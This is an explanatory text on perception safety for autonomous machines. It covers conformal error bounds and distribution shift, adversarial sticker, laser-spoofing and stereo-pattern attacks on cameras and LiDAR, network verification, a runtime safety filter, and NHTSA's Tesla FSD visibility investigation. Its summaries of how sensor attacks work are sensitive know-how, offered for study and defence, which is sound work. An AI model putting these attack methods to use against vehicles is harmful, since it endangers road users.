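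The 95 per cent is an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 99 independent errors, an unlucky set can easily give a bound that covers only about 91 per cent of new errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with this by adding a separate probability that the calibration fails, and by assuming that errors are independent, which is stronger than assuming they are exchangeable.

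A machine makes many estimates in a run, and the proof needs all of them to be within their bounds. The simplest method calibrates each time step separately and divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 100 steps and 95 per cent confidence overall, each step may fail with a probability of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The position k must not exceed N, or the sample contains no error large enough to serve as the bound. This requires

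(N + 1) × 0.0005 ≥ 1

so N must be at least 1,999 recorded runs. Even then, the bound for each step is the largest error seen at that step in any run, so one strange picture can decide it.

Taking the largest error from each whole run avoids dividing the allowed 5 per cent failure probability among the steps. Nineteen runs are then enough for a 95 per cent bound on all 100 steps together, even if errors within a run are strongly related. The drawback is that the same bound applies in every state, easy or difficult.

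### Bounds that depend on the state

Geng and colleagues use a separate bound for each region of states, which is a compromise between these two methods. In each region, they take the largest error from each run and calculate a conformal bound from those values. They divide the 5 per cent failure probability among a few regions instead of all the time steps. With seven equal shares, 139 runs through each region are enough.

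A search program chooses where to set the boundaries between regions and how to divide up the failure probability. It gives more weight to states the machine visits often and to early steps, whose errors have the most time to build up. The reachability analysis then adds the perception error bound for whichever region the machine is in.

They tested this on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task described earlier, again using a network to estimate the car's position from pictures. They also simulated a small racing car with 21 LiDAR rays and the same dynamics as in the 2019 study. The table compares their bounds with the best results from an earlier method that gives each time step its own bound but calibrates whole runs together. Bound sizes are total widths over 90 steps for Mountain Car and total areas over 50 steps for the racing car.

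| Task and type of bound | Size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, by state (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, by time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, by state (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the reachable sets were 21 per cent smaller than with the time-based method but took five times as long to compute, because a set that straddles two regions has to be analysed once for each. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with the time-based method. For the racing car, the areas differed by only half a per cent. The analysis showed that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.82 for the time-based result in the table.

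The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so whenever the estimate is compatible with both directions, the analysis splits into two branches. To keep the number of branches manageable, the program encloses similar ones in one larger set. Lowering the limit from 300 branches at a time to 100 cut the computing time from 213 to 109 hours without changing the proved distance from the walls. With a limit of 25, the proved distance fell to 9 centimetres.

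### What the 95 per cent covers

If a run's starting state and perception errors come from the same distributions as those used for calibration, the robot has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within the computed sets throughout the run. A robot that makes 1,000 runs a day could therefore leave the sets on as many as 50 of them on average. The proof does not rule out a crash on those runs, although leaving the sets does not necessarily cause one.

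The guarantee is also an average over all runs, like the average error rate in a confusion matrix, so it may not hold for each kind of run. If 4 per cent of the calibration runs take place at dusk and the network is badly wrong in all of them, the bound can be too small for every one of those runs and still cover 95 per cent of runs overall.

Raising the confidence takes a lot of data. By the same formula, a permitted failure rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration runs. At the low failure rates aviation demands, the method needs about as many runs as proving safety by testing alone, though these runs can be simulated if the simulator is realistic enough.

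The most serious problem is that the guarantee fails under distribution shift, when the conditions in use differ from those in calibration. The delayed camera on the landing drone is a measured example. Li and colleagues say their contracts make sense only while the sampled conditions match those in use. Geng and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment did not test whether the guarantee holds under such a shift, because the calibration and test pictures had the same blur. They describe the experiment as covering realistic distribution shift because they had trained the network on sharp pictures.

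The robot's own behaviour can also cause the shift. Dean and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that data collected with one controller may not represent what the camera records under another. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies this problem for vehicles that share space with others. If the error bound makes a car keep farther from its neighbours, they react differently, and the errors used to compute the bound are no longer typical.

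### Replies to distribution shift

Engineers can allow for a change in conditions by enlarging the bound in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method whose guarantee holds as long as the new distribution stays within a chosen distance of the old one. If the probability of any event changes by at most 3 percentage points, a bound that covered 98 per cent of errors in calibration still covers at least 95 per cent. With 99 calibration errors, the engineers would therefore set the bound at the 98th smallest instead of the 95th. If probabilities can change by 5 points or more, no error in the sample is large enough to guarantee 95 per cent coverage. Moving from clear days to foggy nights changes them by far more, and the engineers cannot measure the change without data from the fog.

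Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, instead use a diffusion model, a type of learned generator, to generate data for the new environment, and enlarge the bound to allow for the generator's inaccuracy. They report safe planning in simulation under several kinds of shift. The guarantee depends on a limit to how far the generated data differ from the real environment, much as a proof that uses a surrogate depends on how closely the surrogate matches the camera.

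Two papers address distribution shifts that the robot itself causes. *Who Moved My Distribution?* alternates between calibrating and driving until the bounds settle, while *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* adds an allowance for how new safety margins change behaviour. Neither method is meant for shifts the robot doesn't cause, such as a change in the weather. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses unfamiliar measurements by replacing the measurement-robust barrier's fixed error limit with an adaptive method.

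Engineers can also test the finished system without bounding the perception error. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the final controller from randomly chosen starts and counts the failures. If 1,000 runs produce none, its formula gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.7 per cent of new runs are safe. The test uses the controller that will go into service, so it avoids the shift between one controller and the next. The starts still have to come from the conditions of actual use, and each change to the controller requires a new set of runs.

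## Attacks on cameras and LiDAR, with inputs chosen to cause failure

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of distribution shift that breaks a conformal bound. Unlike bad weather, an attacker searches for the image that causes the network's largest error, so a model of random noise gives no information about how far an attack can push an estimate.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle by adding up 1,024 pixels, half with a weight of +0.5 metres and half with −0.5. If each pixel goes up or down at random by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, most of the changes cancel, and the estimate typically moves by 0.5 × 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.16 metres. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative weight by the same 0.01, which raises the estimate by 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,024 = 5.12 metres. That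 is more than the braking car's 5-metre margin, so the car would hit the obstacle. Random noise would produce this pattern only about once in 10³⁰⁸ pictures, so testing with random noise would not reveal the danger.

Early work on LiDAR showed the same difference. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) first tested false laser echoes that were sent into a sensor without being adapted to the network. Baidu's Apollo driving software never reported a false obstacle, because a real car returns many more points, over a much wider angle, than the false echoes produced. From this test alone, someone could have concluded that the system was robust.

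### The ball around a picture

The usual robustness property concerns one picture p and a limit ε. The network's output must stay safe for every picture p′ in which no pixel differs from p by more than ε:

|p′ᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Researchers call this set of pictures the ε-ball. For a tiny linear network, the check takes one line. Let the picture have three pixels, with values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, and let the estimated distance be

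d̂ = 10 + 20p₁ − 10p₂ + 5p₃ = 21 metres

An attacker moves the estimate most by changing every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts it by (20 + 10 + 5)ε = 35ε. With ε = 0.02, the estimate stays between 20.3 and 21.7 metres. If the car can tolerate a change of 1 metre, the property holds up to ε = 1/35 ≈ 0.029, or about 7 of the 255 steps between black and white. In a real network, units switch on and off as the pixels vary within these limits, so a verifier has to bound their effect or split the problem into cases.

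A certificate of this kind covers every change within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But it applies to one picture at a time, and it shows only that the output is stable, not that it is correct. If the obstacle in the example is really 15 metres away, the network is wrong for every version of the picture within the limit.

The ball also poorly describes how camera images change in practice. The passing cloud in an earlier example changed every pixel by 0.05, which is outside a ball of radius 0.029. A black sticker on a white sign changes the pixels it covers by almost 1. Tilting the landing camera by one degree moved the runway corner by 35 pixels, and rain can blur the whole scene.

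As with the pixel ranges in the cloud example, most pictures in the ball never occur. With ε = 2/255, each pixel of a grey 32 by 32 picture can take five values, so the ball contains 5¹⁰²⁴ pictures, a number with 716 digits. Only five of these are the original or a uniform change in its brightness. An attacker could produce one of the others by altering the digital picture on its way to the network, but could hardly do so with a printed sticker. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that earlier work on attacks at the lens mostly treats them as changes to the image, without modelling the optics.

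### What verifiers can certify

An annual competition measures progress on such problems. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 97 per cent of the winner's score. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of it from prompts.

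The largest network had 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, though some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. Typical image problems used 32-by-32-pixel colour images, networks with a few million parameters, and a 100-second time limit. An object-detection problem used 52-by-52-pixel images and a much smaller version of the YOLO detector.

Certification is demanding even on small pictures. The table shows three networks trained to be easy to certify. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200.

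| Pictures | ε | Labelled correctly | Labelled correctly and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Across these and three wider networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5 per cent of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

One set of problems models a robot's camera more closely. The task is to determine whether an image's label stays the same when the camera moves slightly. The images are 32 by 56 pixels, and the movements are about ten micrometres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre a second covers ten micrometres in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

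Eight verifiers produced at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result.

### Stickers and altered signs

Attacks on real cameras mostly use printed patterns, and the best evidence on ordinary cars is much less alarming than the laboratory results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 by putting patterned stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to hide them from the cars' sign recognition. They designed the stickers with three published methods, using two publicly available networks because the carmakers' own networks are secret.

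The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, and succeeded in all three for the other two. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent against networks the attacks were not designed for. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and neither method could hide the speed-limit sign from it. The researchers drove at 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons. They counted a success when the car failed to display the sign, so the test does not show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

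Three of the four cars had an unexpected defence against attacks that hide signs. After detecting a sign for one second, they stored it for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. Uber's software in Tempe did the opposite, discarding an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. To hide a sign from a car that stores signs, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If the car has five independent chances and the attack works on each with a probability of 0.5, the sign stays hidden only 0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, an attack that shows the car a false sign has to succeed only once, which happens 97 per cent of the time.

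Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the published attacks on this basis. One method hid a stop sign in 57 per cent of frames when the attacker knew the network, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6 per cent. But memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars, because all six failed against the one car without it, and both successes were against a car that had it.

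Attacks work better on research vehicles. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), changing patterns on a phone screen steered a small test vehicle left and right on demand, with a 100 per cent success rate in two environments, although it was programmed to go straight. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 model car, and the pattern misled three families of detector 66 to 73 per cent of the time. Its success rate had been higher in simulation, a sim-to-real gap that the researchers attribute to simulated scenes that did not match the real ones.

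Repeating patterns can make stereo cameras misjudge distance. These cameras find distance by measuring how far an object shifts between two pictures taken side by side. Suppose an obstacle 20 metres away shifts by 10 pixels and has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Software that matches a stripe with its neighbour measures a shift of 15 pixels and places the obstacle about 13 metres away, or measures 5 and places it at 40. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a chequered pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it then appeared close enough to trigger automatic braking in the car behind. They found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, but the announcement gives no success rates.

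### False and missing LiDAR points

An attacker can shine a laser at a LiDAR to make it record false objects or miss real ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that the first attacks added a few hundred false points, and that later ones could alter about 7,000 points across 83 degrees or remove almost all the real points across 80 degrees.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested such attacks outside the laboratory in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). On a private road, they tried to hide a pedestrian from the LiDAR on a car approaching at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They used two commercial sensors, one of which codes its pulses so that it can recognise its own echoes. The table gives the share of frames in which the detection software missed the pedestrian when the car was travelling at 60 kilometres an hour.

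| Distance to pedestrian | Uncoded, no attack | Uncoded, attacked | Coded, no attack | Coded, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The attack on the uncoded sensor is convincing because it hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. With the coded sensor, the attack succeeded less often at short range, which Sato and colleagues attribute to occasional equipment failures. But at 20 to 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian just as often without the attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there.

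They also attacked a small driverless vehicle running the open-source software Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car without the attack, but hit it at about 5 kilometres an hour with the attack. In another test, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Software was not driving in the 60-kilometre-an-hour tests, so the high-speed crash is an inference, but a reasonable one for a car that relies mainly on a similar LiDAR.

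Missing LiDAR points cause a collision only under certain conditions. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, lists a sustained attack, a nearby target and a car that trusts its LiDAR over its other sensors. Attacks on localization, which make a car misjudge its own position, often failed in cities and indoors, where a scan contains many distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works better in such places, but also shows that a car can detect it by comparing LiDAR data with data from its motion sensors.

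*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that a camera can expose a false LiDAR object when the attack is simple. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies, demonstrates in simulation that this protection disappears if an attacker deceives both sensors consistently. *ATLAS* (2026) provides more than 460,000 LiDAR scans with simulated attacks, which developers can use to test their defences. The data include how each attack begins and builds up.

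### A safety filter for the taxiing aircraft

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses a network verifier while the machine is running. In its main example, a simulated aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second using the image-based position estimator from the taxiing research described earlier. An attacker alters each pixel by up to ε to steer the aircraft off a runway that extends 10 metres either side of the centre line.

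Ten times a second, GUARDIAN works out where the aircraft could be. The true picture must lie within ε of the one received, so the verifier computes the lowest and highest estimates, a and b, that the network could give for any picture in that ball. If the network's error on unaltered pictures is at most r, the true state lies in the set

S = [a − r, b + r]

The second part is a function V, computed in advance by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid method used earlier to find failures. V(s) is zero or more if some sequence of steering commands keeps the aircraft on the runway from state s, whatever the permitted disturbances do. For a proposed command u, the filter computes

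Φ(u) = the smallest value of V(f(s, u)) over all s in S and all disturbances

If Φ(u) is zero or more, the aircraft uses the command. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command with the largest Φ.

Suppose the received picture puts the aircraft 5 metres left of the centre line, pointing 5 degrees back towards it. The ordinary controller commands a gentle right turn, with 1.5 degrees of steering. But given the verifier's result and the error allowance, the aircraft could be 8.7 metres left of the centre line and pointing 18 degrees away from it. From there, ignoring disturbances, it would drift to about 9.9 metres before running parallel to the edge, even with a full right turn. If it first turned gently for a tenth of a second, it would drift past 10 metres, so GUARDIAN commands the full 12 degrees.

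In the published test, ε was 0.021, or about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. The unprotected aircraft left the runway and the protected one did not. Each decision took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. For a few metres, the set of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge, but a full right turn was the safe direction for all of them. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 paths consistent with the computed sets, and all stayed on the runway. All the paths follow a single attacked run, so they do not represent 100,000 different attacks.

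The proof needs one steering direction that is safe for every possible state near the edge of the safe region. If ε is so large that the aircraft could be near either side of the runway, no such direction exists. GUARDIAN tolerates more uncertainty than some alternatives. In a simpler one-dimensional test, GUARDIAN kept the system safe when ε was doubled, while the measurement-robust barrier described earlier permitted no action.

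The pictures have only 8 by 16 pixels. Boeing's TaxiNet takes 216,000 numbers per picture, nearly 1,700 times as many, and at that size the bounds would probably be looser and take longer to compute. The assumed ε is the more basic limit, because the filter cannot determine how much an attacker will change each pixel. A marking painted on the runway can change a pixel by far more than 0.021, and then the true state may lie outside S. The bound r must also hold, and it can fail even without an attacker, as the misread runway marking showed.

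### Are there easier ways to cause a crash?

An attacker who wants one crash can remove a stop sign or throw a rock, with no knowledge of neural networks. The journalist Adam Ismail gives another reason to doubt the threat in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), where he argues that hiding a stop sign has limited effect because a self-driving car will still see cross traffic and brake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a supporting case in which attacks made more than 70 per cent of detections fail but had no effect on the complete driving system.

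Sato and colleagues concede that their equipment is expensive, but see no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads. They also argue that a laser attack differs from rock throwing because it can damage the technology's reputation. Before publishing, they warned companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars, and they note that these companies may have their own defences. Cost is a weaker objection to passive methods, such as placing mirrors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors can add or hide objects in a LiDAR scan, much as shiny walls did in the racing car's hallway.

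For ordinary cars today, the sceptics have the better evidence, since most stickers failed and a stolen sign also misleads human drivers. The threat is greater for fleets because cars with the same software share its weaknesses, so one pattern that works could affect every one that passes, and even a briefly detected false object can cause hard braking.

Some of these failures can also happen without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo-camera research, points out that repeated patterns occur naturally, for example on fences, so "it becomes a safety problem". Her team changed the depth software to recognise ambiguous matches instead of training it on more striped pictures. This change should help with both natural patterns and deliberate attacks.

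## Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare, fog and dust

Low sun, fog and dust can hide a vehicle from a camera. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in such conditions. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes in reduced visibility with FSD switched on, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's main concern is that FSD did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver too late.

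### The nine crashes

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that led to the investigation, all involving Teslas that entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. In the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a Model Y hit a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona (Shakir, 2024). Another crash involved an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and nine crashes. The totals for deaths and injuries remained at one each. Six more recent incidents awaited analysis.

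In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to its warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA has concerns about both the original system and the updated one. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

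The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA (2025) is also auditing late crash reports, and says Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that Tesla says it has fixed.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate from the nine crashes. That would require the distance cars have driven in fog, glare and dust with FSD on, and a comparable figure for human drivers. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather.

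That request is one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which the agency sent in July. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish eight of its answers. By early December, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. The public can check little of what Tesla has said. When Land Line published *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were blacked out or were requests from Tesla for redaction. Tesla argued that publishing its answers would help competitors.

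### Tesla's position

Tesla's main defence is that FSD only assists the driver. According to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, the company has repeatedly said the system cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

This defence depends on drivers knowing when to intervene. NHTSA says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. The agency also asks whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, is accurate. One is that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives a driver who believes it less reason to take over in fog.

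Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the problem of glare, according to the NHTSA summary that closed the first stage of the investigation. How far that could be true depends on what glare does to a camera image.

### What glare, fog and dust do to a picture

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They remove some of the light travelling from an object to the camera and add scattered daylight from everywhere else. A common formula for a pixel's brightness p is

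p = p₀t + a(1 − t), with t = e^(−kd)

where p₀ is the brightness in clear air, a is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and k is the fog's density. The fraction t of the original light that gets through shrinks exponentially with distance.

Suppose fog limits a person's view to about 100 metres, so k is roughly 0.03 per metre. A dark car has a brightness of 0.2 and the surface just behind it 0.5, so in clear air they differ by about 77 of the 255 steps between black and white. In the fog, the difference falls to 17 steps at 50 metres and 4 steps at 100 metres. At 150 metres it is less than one step, and the camera's random noise hides it.

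Glare destroys information in another way, by filling the cells of the camera chip. Each cell can hold only so much charge, and once full it reports the maximum however much more light arrives. A white lorry and the bright sky behind it then become one white patch. Sunlight scattered by the lens or a dirty windscreen also lowers contrast in the rest of the picture, much as fog does. A shorter exposure keeps the cells from filling but leaves the shadows darker and noisier.

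If "photon counting" means that FSD works from the sensor's raw readings, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail lost in saturated pixels. It also would not help at 150 metres in the fog, where too little of the car's light reaches the camera.

Airborne dust scatters light as fog does, but it is patchier. A vehicle on a dry road can raise a dust cloud that hides the vehicle while the roadsides and sky stay clearly visible.

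In the notation of the sensor map, thick fog gives

h(s₁, e) ≈ h(s₂, e)

where s₁ is an empty road and s₂ is the same road with a stopped car 150 metres ahead. A controller that acts only on the present picture cannot brake for one and drive on for the other. It can only slow down for both.

### Why the network can stay confident

A network does not automatically become unsure when a picture contains less information. Consider a toy detector that looks for a car in one patch of road. It measures the contrast c of any car-like edges there and computes

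z = 10c − 4

probability of a car = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In clear air, a car's edges might give c = 0.8, and the detector assigns a 98 per cent probability to a car being there. In fog, the same car might give c = 0.1, and that probability drops to 5 per cent. The detector then assigns a 95 per cent probability to the road being clear.

The −4 comes from training. Most patches of road in the training pictures contain no car, so the output stays near zero unless edges raise it. This works well in clear air, where a smooth grey patch is almost always empty road. In fog, a smooth grey patch could be anything, but the formula has no term for fog.

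Adding foggy pictures to the training data helps only if their labels are right. If people mark the cars by eye, they leave out every car that the fog hides completely, and training then rewards the network for reporting an empty road. Developers can avoid this by taking the labels from another sensor, or from later frames when the car is visible.

### A detector for bad visibility

Tesla introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began to phase out radar. The system is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and alert the driver. It resembles the run-time guard that rejected doubtful pictures for the taxiing aircraft, except that a car on a motorway cannot stop and wait for a better picture.

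Tesla has not published how its system detects glare, fog and dust, but NHTSA's questions suggest that it uses a trained classifier. The agency asks how many training images show these conditions, where Tesla set the threshold for an alert, and how often the system was right and wrong. A typical detector scores each image on signs such as missing fine detail, large white areas or unusually even brightness, and raises an alert when the score passes the threshold.

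Such a detector has the same weaknesses as any other perception network. The back of a white lorry or a field of snow can resemble fog, and a dust cloud that hides only the vehicle ahead may barely change the whole image's score. The detector also uses the same cameras as the main network, so conditions missing from its training data may well be missing from the main network's too.

False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous conditions are rare. Suppose the view is dangerously poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and the detector raises an alert in 95 per cent of those minutes and, by mistake, in 1 per cent of the clear ones. It then gives 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about ten alerts in eleven are false, and drivers will learn to ignore them. Engineers can raise the threshold until only 0.1 per cent of clear minutes trigger an alert. That leaves about 100 false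 alerts, but the detector might then catch only 70 of the 100 bad minutes.

NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility led to more misses. It has also asked about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The reason for that update is not public. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is false, but a driver who has looked away is more likely to miss it.

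The alert also has to come early. At 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), a car in fog with 60 metres of visibility reaches a stopped vehicle two seconds after the vehicle comes into view. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 109 metres to stop. To stop within 60 metres, the car must already have slowed to about 20 metres a second. The detector therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible. NHTSA wants to know how long FSD takes to recognise an area of poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver.

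### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and LiDAR

Musk's best-known argument for using only cameras, in a post that Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reproduces, is that "humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial networks are the only way to a general solution. The premise is true and shows that vision can be enough to drive about as well as people do, but not that a particular camera and network are as good as an eye and a brain, or that other sensors add nothing. People also crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down or stop. A camera-only car could also slow down or stop, but only if it recognised the fog.

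Musk's other argument is that sensors can disagree. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to decide which to trust. Older car radars measure height poorly and can register a bridge over the road as a stopped vehicle. In messages to Electrek, reported in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar added more noise than signal. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the choice. Fred Lambert, the site's editor, replied that such radars existed by the time of the exchange, and Musk did not answer that point.

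The record of false braking gives this second argument mixed support. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation into Teslas from 2021 and 2022 that slowed suddenly for no visible reason, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Complaints and field reports covered about 25,900 of 695,000 vehicles, but the agency found no collisions. If radar had been the main source of false alarms, removing it should have made them rarer. Instead, some of the data were consistent with a problem introduced by the switch to cameras. But reports fell to 45 in 2024 and to three in the first half of 2026 without a return to radar, so Tesla's software updates probably fixed much of the problem. Both trends are uncertain, because complaints also rose and fell with publicity.

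The argument for adding sensors is that different sensors fail in different conditions. Suppose the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, always in fog, and a second sensor misses one in 100. If fog doesn't affect the second sensor, both miss one obstacle in 100,000. If the second sensor's misses also come mostly in fog, and it misses half the obstacles there, both miss one in 2,000, even though the second sensor still misses one in 100 overall.

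Radar comes close to the favourable case. Its waves pass through fog and most dust with little loss because they are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. LiDAR uses near-infrared light, which fog and dust scatter much as they scatter visible light. Jalopnik's statement that these conditions hardly affect radar or LiDAR is therefore right about radar but overstated for LiDAR, which helps more in darkness than in fog. LiDAR also has an advantage in glare because it supplies its own light and filters out most other wavelengths, though direct sunlight still adds noise.

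Radar is particularly good at measuring the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead. The argument for it is strong in the crashes that became known through Tesla's answers, where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The argument is weaker for the death in Rimrock, since a pedestrian reflects far less radar than a car does. More sensors also do not make up for bad software. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and LiDAR, and it still hit a pedestrian it had detected.

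A car that brakes whenever either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle will also brake for the false alarms of both, as Musk's argument implies. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by trusting the radar more when the camera's view is poor, but this again requires a way to detect poor visibility. Robotaxis such as Waymo's combine cameras, radar and LiDAR, so disagreements between sensors can be managed.

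Tesla may have its own evidence on the limits of camera-only perception. It gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits. Electrek takes the title to mean that Tesla knew radar would detect what cameras miss, but this is a guess because the document's contents are not public.

### Hazards without a broken part

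In all these examples, every component works as designed. The camera records the fog correctly, and the computer runs the network without a fault. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard that Zoox applies to its hardware, covers malfunctions, so it does not apply to these cases. Its companion, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the intended function is not good enough, a subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

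The standard calls a weakness in the system a functional insufficiency, which may be a limit of performance or a gap in the specification. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that makes the system react in a way that leads to hazardous behaviour. For a camera-only car, the insufficiency might be that the network cannot detect a vehicle below a certain contrast. The triggering condition is then low sun on a dirty windscreen, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car keeps its speed. Whether anyone is harmed depends on whether there is a vehicle ahead and whether the driver reacts. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching because the system usually copes.

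Developers look for such combinations and classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find more of the unknown ones, through analysis, simulation and road tests. For glare, they could improve the sensing, lower the car's speed, disable the system in those conditions, or warn the driver. A warning counts as a remedy only if there is evidence that drivers respond to it in time.

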